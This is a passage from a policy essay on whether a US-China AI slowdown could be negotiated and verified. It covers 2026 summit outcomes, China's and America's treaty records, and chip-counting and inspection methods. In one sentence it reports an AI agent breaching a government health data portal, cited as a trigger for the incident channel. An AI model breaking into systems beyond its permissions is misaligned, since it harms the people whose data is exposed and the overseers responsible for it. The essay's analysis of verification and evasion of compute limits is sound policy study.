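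The Global Times, a state newspaper, was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. This was a reasonable description of the part about export controls. Amodei had offered pacing and containment as one package, so China's hostile reaction does not show how it would have responded to pacing alone.

### The September summit

Ten days later Xi visited Washington. The two governments had just held their first AI dialogue under Trump, more than two years after their talks in Geneva, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the White House, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

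At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts each government published, which are nearly identical. The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by" November, and the Chinese said "in" November. The White House also announced that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

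The channel is a confidence-building measure, meaning a modest step that lowers mistrust without limiting anyone's capabilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Such break-ins had already happened elsewhere, including the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health data portal.

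Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. A 2025 Chinese rule already requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but it is unclear whether that would cover a model that misbehaved inside a laboratory and harmed no one outside it.

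A hotline only helps if both sides answer it, and China has a poor record of doing so. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Triolo thinks the AI channel could work in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it. The first serious incident will be better evidence of whether the channel works than the announcement was.

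Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said these limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. They still matter for premise 2, because China agreed in writing to modest measures on AI less than two weeks after its state press had called an American proposal a plan for containment.

### What the two sides agreed in Shenzhen

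Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Accounts of the meeting did not match.

| | Chinese account | American accounts |
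|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks | Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" |
| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | Bessent said that humans should be involved in military decisions |
| Details published | None | None |

China's state news agency Xinhua, as summarised in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), presents the point about human control as something Xi called for. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that, by China's account, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI.

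Trump announced the guardrails at the White House the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what they would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply to the two countries. After the summit, Trump told an interviewer that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

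Some reports described the outcome in firmer terms. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) puts "minimum guardrails" in quotation marks, as though the leaders had agreed on those words. The phrase is probably a journalist's paraphrase or a translation, because it appears in neither the Xinhua account summarised by Global Times nor Trump's quoted remarks. AI is also not among the main subjects listed for the declaration that Trump and Xi signed with Vladimir Putin the same day. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) gives these as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war.

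#### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. In a television interview on 20 November, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

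If Bessent is right, the agreement goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But his two phrases describe different promises. A rule on "any" decision would cover a drone's choice of target, while a rule on "major" actions might cover only the order to start an attack. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may not control any of them.

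VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the only evidence for the agreement is one American official's account of a conversation. China's published statements are consistent with that account but do not confirm it.

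#### The next meeting

According to the September announcements, another round of the dialogue would take place in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government's published account describes a separate AI session for officials or experts.

The next opportunity is the summit of the G20 group of large economies, which Trump will host at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend. The main topics are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). The two presidents also have tariffs and the expiring trade truce to settle, which will leave less time for AI safety.

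### The American position

No American government has proposed a slowdown to China. Biden's administration came closest to laying the groundwork for one in October 2023, when it ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, though it did not limit the size of those runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Trump's administration has since opposed international limits in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". After Xi's visit a year later, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

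Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in a speech to the leaders gathered in Shenzhen, adding that "we won't allow that to happen", according to The Daily Jagran. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's appeal for cooperation on AI safety at the same summit. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed during the visit that guardrails were good.

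These statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies and to anything that slows development, but accepts a few safety measures negotiated directly with Xi. Bessent makes a similar distinction, saying that human involvement in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition" but that the United States must stay ahead in the race. On this reading, Washington would accept a hotline, exchanges on testing and a rule on human involvement in military decisions, but not a slowdown.

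This could change, because Republicans lost ground in the November midterms and some Democrats want much stricter limits on AI than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. But she does not speak for her party's leaders, and Trump has two years left in office.

### The Chinese objection about chips

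Beijing's main complaint about American proposals is that Washington asks for cooperation while restricting China's access to chips. In the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on frontier safety but denies it frontier compute. The complaint became more pointed in November, when Washington issued its latest chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

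The objection is weak against modest measures. China would benefit from a warning about a runaway American AI agent whatever chips it could buy, and it accepted the incident channel while export controls were in place. The objection is much stronger against a limit on compute. American companies already have far more compute than Chinese ones, so a freeze would keep China behind while export controls also restricted the chips it could buy. Declaring its chips to inspectors could also reveal which ones had reached China in breach of American law and expose the suppliers to punishment.

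Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on AI, but it is unclear how much China would concede. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. Lee says that each country wants to avoid depending on technology the other controls. If so, permission to buy American chips may be worth less to Beijing than it seems, because a later president could withdraw it. But China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule, which restricts the remote use of advanced chips, so Beijing evidently still values access to them.

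Washington might also be unwilling to give China what it wants in return. According to KJZZ, Trump says he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, although he concedes that China would then make its own.

### The American objection about time

American sceptics suspect that Beijing takes part in talks to gain time. McGuire says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, China would gain from talks that persuaded the United States to wait while Chinese chipmakers improved. Bessent thinks those chipmakers are "probably many years behind", so China could benefit from a long delay.

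The diplomatic record partly supports this suspicion. The two sides agreed in 2023 to hold talks, but six months passed before they met in Geneva, and another 28 months before the next dialogue. But a change of president in Washington accounts for part of the second gap, and Trump showed little interest in limits on AI. The talks also didn't slow the United States down, since Washington kept tightening its chip controls and made no promise to hold back development while the two sides negotiated.

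Export controls are another possible explanation for China's interest in the talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times that China needs to stop a spiral of new controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. Xi's warm words on AI safety may therefore be partly meant to keep Trump friendly. That would make them weaker evidence of concern about AI, but it would also mean that China wants something Washington can give.

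The objection about time would become serious if American companies slowed down during negotiations. Washington could reduce that risk by refusing to slow down until an agreement takes effect for both sides on the same day. Short deadlines would also help, since a government that only wants delay would find that harder to hide if it had to declare its data centres within 60 days.

### Refusal, bargaining or an untested position

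China has refused American arms control proposals often enough, most recently this spring, that its refusals are easy to recognise. It has no similar record on an AI slowdown, because no government has asked it to accept one. Chinese officials attacked an essay by a private citizen who also wanted to restrict China's chips, but their reaction is weak evidence of how they would answer an American president who offered equal limits.

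China has shown some signs of bargaining. Its officials raised American technology restrictions in Geneva in 2024 and publicly opposed the new chip rule around the Shenzhen summit. But Beijing has never said that it would limit its AI if Washington lifted the controls. It may be saving that offer for a real negotiation, or it may not intend to make it.

China's position on a slowdown is therefore untested, which leaves premise 2 unproven, though not refuted. China's likely answer also depends on what the United States proposes. China would probably reject a freeze at present levels, for the same reason that it resists limits on its nuclear arsenal. It would more readily accept an equal ceiling high enough to let it catch up, but the United States would find that harder to offer. Under a ban on letting AI improve itself without human approval, it would matter less who has more chips, and leading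 Chinese scientists have already endorsed such a ban.

While Washington itself opposes a slowdown, nobody can fully test whether China would cooperate with one. Smaller tests are possible sooner, such as whether China confirms in writing what Bessent says Xi agreed to on military decisions, sends technical experts to the next dialogue, or uses the new channel to report an accident at one of its own companies. The last would be the most informative, because Beijing would have to admit something embarrassing that the United States might not otherwise have found out.

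## How far past conduct predicts future compliance

Premise 3 is that China would sign a slowdown agreement and then break it. China has broken enough promises to make this plausible, but it has also kept many, so we can't assume it always cheats. How well this record predicts China's compliance with an AI agreement depends on why China broke those promises, and on whether a government's conduct under one promise predicts its conduct under another.

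### Refusing, failing and cheating

People who say that China can't be trusted may mean that it refuses to make promises, can't make its own companies and agencies keep them, or makes promises and then cheats. Premise 3 is about cheating, but people often support it with evidence of refusal or weak control.

China's refusals to limit its warheads and to sign the Seoul statement on AI risk thresholds are relevant to premise 2. They may also count slightly against premise 3, because a government that meant to ignore its promises would have had less reason to refuse. But if China mostly signs agreements it expects to be easy to keep, its record of keeping them is weak evidence of whether it would keep a demanding one.

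The clearest case of weak control by Beijing is CFC-11, a banned refrigerant that private firms in China kept making until foreign scientists noticed and the government cracked down. Beijing would probably find frontier AI easier to control, because it depends on a few large companies with enormous data centres. It is less clear whether a civilian regulator could supervise a military laboratory.

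Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, report the view of the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes that most treaty violations come from vague wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances rather than calculated cheating. Downs and Jones warn against excusing too many breaches this way, because a government that can pass off a breach as an accident has less reason to prevent one. Outsiders often can't tell whether a breach was deliberate, though if American intelligence is right that Pakistan received complete M-11 missiles, Beijing almost certainly knew. An AI agreement could avoid the question of intent by making each government answerable for every large data centre on its territory, so that the other side would have to prove that a breach had happened but not who had wanted it.

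### Whether governments judge one another by the past

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a state's past behaviour affects how others treat it. Most of their research is about resolve, a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants. Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling held that backing down in one place invited challenges elsewhere. Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics*, concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that governments attribute a rival's unwelcome firmness to its character but its retreats to circumstances, so a rival that retreats doesn't gain a reputation for weakness.

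*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) finds that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it favoured Germany, whatever the Allies had done before. Similarly, Moscow repeatedly made threats and backed down between 1958 and 1962, yet American and British officials found its threats more credible as Soviet power grew.

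Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) disagree in *Revisiting Reputation*. They studied 2,332 military threats and clashes between 1816 and 2001, and counted a state as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force. A state that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years, even after they adjusted for how often each state got into disputes. The effect was weaker, about 60%, among countries that had only watched the state back down. A change of leader made no clear difference.

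They also explain how Press could have missed the effect. Past behaviour changes what governments believe about a rival's interests, and once a crisis begins, officials discuss those interests without mentioning the events that revealed them. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Britain's conduct in Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for a colonial possession. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would miss this reasoning.

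The foreign minister was wrong, and Britain retook the islands. These scholars disagree mainly about whether governments use the past to predict each other's behavior, and the Falklands case shows that governments can rely on the past and still predict wrongly.

### From resolve to treaties

Resolve is also different from honesty. A state's willingness to fight over disputed islands doesn't determine whether it will keep its treaties, so none of this research directly shows how China would behave under a slowdown.

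The finding that the past matters more when the issues are similar probably does apply to an AI slowdown. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, a state that had backed down over territory the year before was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over other issues had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which may have been due to chance.

Downs and Jones similarly argue that a state has several reputations for keeping treaties, not just one. They say a breach should lower expectations of compliance only for agreements that become burdensome for similar reasons and that the state values no more than the one it broke. For example, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but paid its NATO bills, and the UN arrears gave NATO officials no reason to worry about their own funding.

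By this reasoning, China's record on CFC-11 and soybeans is a poor guide to how it would treat an AI agreement, because the difficulty of policing foam makers or buying more soybeans has little to do with military power. Its record on missile exports is a better guide. Much also depends on how much Beijing fears uncontrolled AI. If the fear is strong, Beijing would value a slowdown more than most of its earlier promises, and its past breaches would be weak evidence of whether it would comply. If it sees a slowdown mainly as a concession to Washington, its record on other unwanted concessions is fairly good evidence.

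States do seem to acquire reputations for keeping promises. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites research showing that countries seek out states that honour their alliances and offer them better terms. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) studies promises of restraint, which are closer to a slowdown agreement than threats are. It argues that the credibility of such promises depends on a state's power and its reputation for restraint. In its survey experiment, Americans were less willing to believe a Chinese promise in an island dispute after reading that China had broken its word in a different one.

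People may also judge a rival more harshly than an ally for the same conduct. In a 2024 experiment, 1,515 Americans read an invented story about a future military build-up by either China or Japan. Learning that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace reduced their belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.16 points for Japan's. Learning this did not measurably reduce their willingness to work with either government. Officials with access to intelligence may react differently than ordinary citizens reading a story.

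### Who would punish a leader for breaking a promise?

A leader's promise is easier to believe if the leader would suffer at home for breaking it. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more credibly because their leaders face stronger domestic audiences. If the same logic applies to promises, an American president's signature on a slowdown agreement should be more credible than Xi Jinping's.

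Later research weakened this contrast. An autocrat also faces audience costs if powerful insiders object to broken commitments and can join forces to remove him, and if foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964, was vulnerable in this way. In disputes from 1946 to 1999, a country had an estimated chance of about 27% of answering a military challenge with threats or force, whether the challenger was a democracy or a one-party state. The chance was 48% if the challenger was a "personalist" regime, in which one leader controls appointments and the security services.

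*China in Xi's "New Era"* describes a return to personal rule in China, with Xi in control of the party, the army and the police. The U.S. Institute of Peace (2023) calls him arguably the most powerful leader in the history of the People's Republic, with no credible rivals. If so, Chinese insiders could do little to punish him for breaking an agreement, which makes premise 3 more plausible as a claim about cheating. The same power would make it easier for him to force companies to comply, so the premise is less plausible as a claim about weak control.

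Chinese citizens object to broken promises. Li and Chen (2021) found in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults that approval of the government fell substantially when it didn't follow through on threats and commitments. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* found in experiments that people disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat but approved of vague bluster that wasn't followed by action. In such experiments, researchers tell people what the government did, but if China secretly broke an AI agreement, censors could keep most citizens from finding out.

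Audience costs may not be a strong restraint on an American president either. Case studies of real crises have found that they mattered only occasionally, as a secondary factor, where the public was already hawkish. Experiments have also produced mixed results on whether American voters punish a president who breaks a promise to stay out of a conflict. Some voters might even reward a president for abandoning a slowdown that they thought helped China.

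### China's promises compared

The table compares 11 Chinese promises. The first three columns of answers are judgements, and several outcomes rest on American assessments that China disputes.

| Promise | Did compliance serve China's interest? | Could others see a breach? | Was a penalty likely? | Did the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban (1984) | Unclear | No | No | Probably not at first |
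| Missile export pledges (1992–2000) | Mostly not | Partly, through intelligence | Yes, but Washington kept lifting or waiving sanctions | No |
| Nuclear export pledge (1996) | Yes, it helped China buy American technology | Partly, through intelligence | Yes | Mostly |
| Moratorium on nuclear tests (1996) | Partly | Large tests yes, very small ones no | Mainly diplomatic | For large tests; small ones disputed |
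| Chemical weapons ban (1997) | Mostly | Yes at declared sites | Fairly likely | No proven breach |
| End of CFC-11 production (2010) | Yes for Beijing, no for some firms | Yes, after several years | Mild | Firms broke it, then Beijing enforced it |
| Commercial hacking pledge (2015) | Partly | Partly, and often late | Yes in 2015, less of a threat by 2018 | Partly, for a time |
| Statement on the Spratly Islands (2015) | No | Yes, by satellite | No | No |
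| Control of fentanyl-type drugs (2019) | Partly, for better relations with Washington | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but trade moved to ingredients |
| Farm trade rules (2020) | Cheap to keep | Yes | Possible | Mostly |
| Extra purchases (2020) | No | Yes | Possible, but Washington imposed none | No |

China usually kept its promises when compliance was easy or useful, and broke them when it had to give up something it wanted. It did so even when anyone could see the violation, as when it armed the Spratlys or failed to make purchases it had promised, because it faced few consequences. A serious threat of sanctions seems to have worked better, as with commercial hacking in 2015, but not over missile sales, where Washington kept lifting the sanctions.

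This is roughly what the inequality for cheating predicts, but 11 cases are too few to prove it. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, which leaves fewer than two cases per combination on average. None of the cases had the combination that matters most, in which compliance was a major burden for China, a breach would be detected quickly, and a heavy, lasting penalty was almost certain. Advocates of a verified slowdown want to create those conditions, so China's record doesn't directly test their proposal.

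The cases are also not a representative sample. Disputed promises get more attention than those quietly kept, which can make China's record look worse than it is, although undiscovered breaches are counted as compliance. Explaining compliance by China's interests can be circular if the only evidence that a promise suited China is that China kept it. Several of these promises also date from the 1990s, when China was much weaker and had more to gain from American goodwill.

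### The American record as seen from Beijing

Chinese officials have their own list of broken or abandoned commitments, and three American withdrawals stand out.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, so that neither side could hope to strike first and block the retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in June 2002, arguing that it stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". China was not a party, but its small arsenal was more exposed to American defences than Russia's.

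China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The United States then restored its sanctions and penalised Chinese companies for trading with Iran. This is probably the most worrying precedent for Beijing, because Iran lost the sanctions relief even though it had passed its inspections.

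The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Trump withdrew the United States from it in August 2019, after the country had accused Russia for five years of building a banned missile. Russia denied the charge, but America's NATO allies supported it. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many such missiles, so Beijing had reason to see the withdrawal as partly aimed at China.

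The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for almost 30 years and destroyed 846 missiles under the INF Treaty before withdrawing from them. Both treaties allowed a party to leave on six months' notice, so leaving was not cheating. The Iran deal had no such clause, and Iran called the American withdrawal a violation. But by the test applied to China, the American record is similar. The United States left each agreement when a president decided that it no longer served American interests, and no other country could impose severe consequences for leaving.

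A country that leaves an agreement openly at least gives the other side a warning. Six months' notice was useful for missiles that take years to develop and deploy, but the lower estimates of the American lead in AI are also about six months.

An AI agreement would also have to outlast the president who signed it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could reverse his promises, as Trump reversed Obama's on Iran. Senate approval would not prevent this, because the Senate had approved both the ABM and INF treaties and two presidents withdrew from them without asking for its consent. A law limiting American companies would be harder to undo, since only Congress could repeal it. But a hostile president could still enforce it weakly. In China, Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so nobody knows whether the next leader would keep his promises.

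### Agreements that do not rest on trust

A bad record matters most when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose American officials see a 40% chance that China would keep a slowdown agreement even if nobody was watching, and a 60% chance that it would cheat whenever it expected to gain. As in the earlier example, a government gains 60 points from a hidden breach and loses 40 if it is caught early, so the chance of detection must be above 60% to deter cheating. If the chance is 50%, a government that cheats whenever it expects to gain will cheat, and the Americans can expect only a 40% chance of compliance. If the chance is 70%, such a government expects to lose 28 − 18 = 10 points by cheating, so it complies too, and China's reputation hardly matters.

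Real governments can misjudge the odds, so a bad record is a good reason to demand more than the minimum verification. It is also a reason to avoid undefined terms like those in the Spratly statement and gaps like the one in the fentanyl rule, and to lift penalties only after the other side has complied. Even with these precautions, a bad record would make it harder to win support for any agreement in both the US Congress and Beijing.

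But a government that breaks some promises may still keep one that others can check. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union was running a huge secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors. In the same years it kept to the INF Treaty, destroying more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of premise 3, which is that China would probably break a costly promise if it expected to get away with it. The American record gives Beijing similar reason to doubt Washington. Whether either government could get away with a breach depends on premises 4 and 5.

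## How mutual verification would work

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases despite deep distrust. This is the best evidence against premise 4, that other countries could not detect Chinese cheating in time.

### The INF inspections

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave the other a list of its banned missiles and the places where it kept them. Inspectors visited those places to check the numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles, and later came back to make sure none had returned. Each side could also make short-notice visits, at first 20 a year. Each kept up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories, where they could check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile.

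The Soviet factory at Votkinsk was difficult to verify because it still made a legal missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The treaty let the Americans use X-ray equipment at the gate to tell the two apart. The inspections lasted 13 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and ended on schedule in 2001.

The main gap was that inspectors could visit only listed sites. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23 missiles, a banned type, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing the treaty, but it had not told the Americans. Inspectors had not found the missiles, which came to light after the governments of Eastern Europe changed. They were few compared with those the Soviet Union destroyed, so the treaty still largely achieved its purpose.

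An AI agreement could use most of these procedures, but chips are harder to police than missiles because they are much smaller and most of them would stay in legal use. Inspectors could prove a breach of a total missile ban by finding one missile in the wrong place, but to prove a breach of a slowdown they would usually also need to know what a chip had been computing. Negotiators could reduce this problem by making any large unregistered group of chips a breach, whatever it was doing.

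The treaty also shows that verification research can come before political agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of deals negotiators could consider, and eventually made the INF Treaty possible.

### What inspectors would have to establish

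*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a non-peer-reviewed working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that what a country declares about its large data centres is true and within the rules, and that it has no large groups of undeclared chips. The paper points out that a cheat needs only one gap, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part.

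Methods also differ in how much help they need from the country under suspicion. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts them into three categories: national technical means, which need little or no access; methods that require the country's permission; and methods that depend on rules about hardware. The table applies these categories to the main layers of verification.

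| Layer | What it can show | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, including those under construction | None | In use |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Records from power companies | Usable with their help |
| Chip counting | How many chips exist and who has them | Factory and sales records, visits | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
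| On-site inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Entry to the site | Usable now |
| Checks on declared chips | What the chips have been computing | Devices in the data centre or features in the chips | Months to years away |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and tests its models | Access like an employee's | Beginning in the United States |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations and hidden sites | Private contact with staff, legal protection | Usable soon |
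| Intelligence | Potentially any breach | None | In use, with uncertain results |

### Looking from outside

Analysts can recognise a large data centre from space mainly by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, usually through large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

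Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10,000-chip limit from an analysis by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Because the limit rests on one analysis, it is only a rough guide, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

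Power records have a similar limit. AI data centres draw a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and some American cryptocurrency mines have a capacity of up to 500 MW. A cheating government could also falsify the records or give a secret site its own power station.

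Satellites and power records are therefore most useful for deciding where inspectors should go. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, although it probably misses some in China. Inspectors could check that many. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of other commercial buildings draw about that much.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. It might put them underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a country could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds this possible but probably much harder than the alternatives,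 because few companies make the pressure vessels and other countries can track the ships that lay power cables. Like other large projects, an underwater data centre would be easiest to detect during construction.

### Counting chips

A hidden data centre needs chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre.

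Once the chips are in a register, inspectors need to see only a sample. Suppose China registers a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, or 1%, to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are where they should be is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to fake, or the owner could show the inspectors a substitute.

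Sampling works only for chips in the register, and millions of chips already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has located just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for very large sites.

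#### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are among the hardest to trace, because a manufacturer's records may show only the first buyer, often a company in a third country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range is itself a problem for inspectors, who could tolerate an error of 10,000 chips much more easily than one of 300,000.

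Beijing could find many of these chips more easily than Washington could. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would ease Beijing's worry about exposing the suppliers, but it would also reward past smuggling, which Congress might not accept.

Another approach is to have chips report where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites two efforts to track chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced tracking software that customers can choose to install, and in March 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Neither helps much with chips that smugglers have already delivered, since their owners can refuse to install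 the software or keep the chips off the internet.

#### China's own chips

TSMC's records also don't cover chips from Chinese factories, such as those SMIC makes for the technology company Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has had more than a year since then to expand production, and outsiders can only estimate its output.

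Inspectors would probably know which factories to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. But China would have to let the inspectors in and show them its past production records, which it could falsify. Inspectors could check those records against the amount of chipmaking machines and memory that foreign companies had sold to China. This would reveal a large discrepancy, but perhaps not 20,000 missing chips.

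Export controls make it harder to count China's chips. When an American company sells a chip under licence, the buyer's name and address are recorded, whereas a ban encourages smuggling and gives China more reason to make its own chips. If the US government wanted to verify an agreement in a few years, it might therefore prefer to let China buy some registered chips now, even if that somewhat narrowed the US lead.

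### Inspectors on site

Once inspectors know of a site, they can go inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and notes that it has the strongest precedent of any method. Inspectors can count the chips, compare the cabling and power supply with the owner's declaration, and look for rooms missing from the plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks the design of nuclear plants like this, starting during construction. It also leaves cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and inspectors could use the same kind of camera to check that nobody removes chips between visits.

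An AI agreement would also need inspections of sites that a country has not declared. The INF Treaty did not allow such inspections, and although the Chemical Weapons Convention does, no member has ever requested one. An annual quota, like the one the INF Treaty set for short-notice visits to declared sites, might make these inspections routine enough that requesting one would not be seen as an accusation.

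Inspections require a lot of staff. Inspectors see only what is there on the day they visit, and they learn little about what the chips are computing.

### What declared chips are doing

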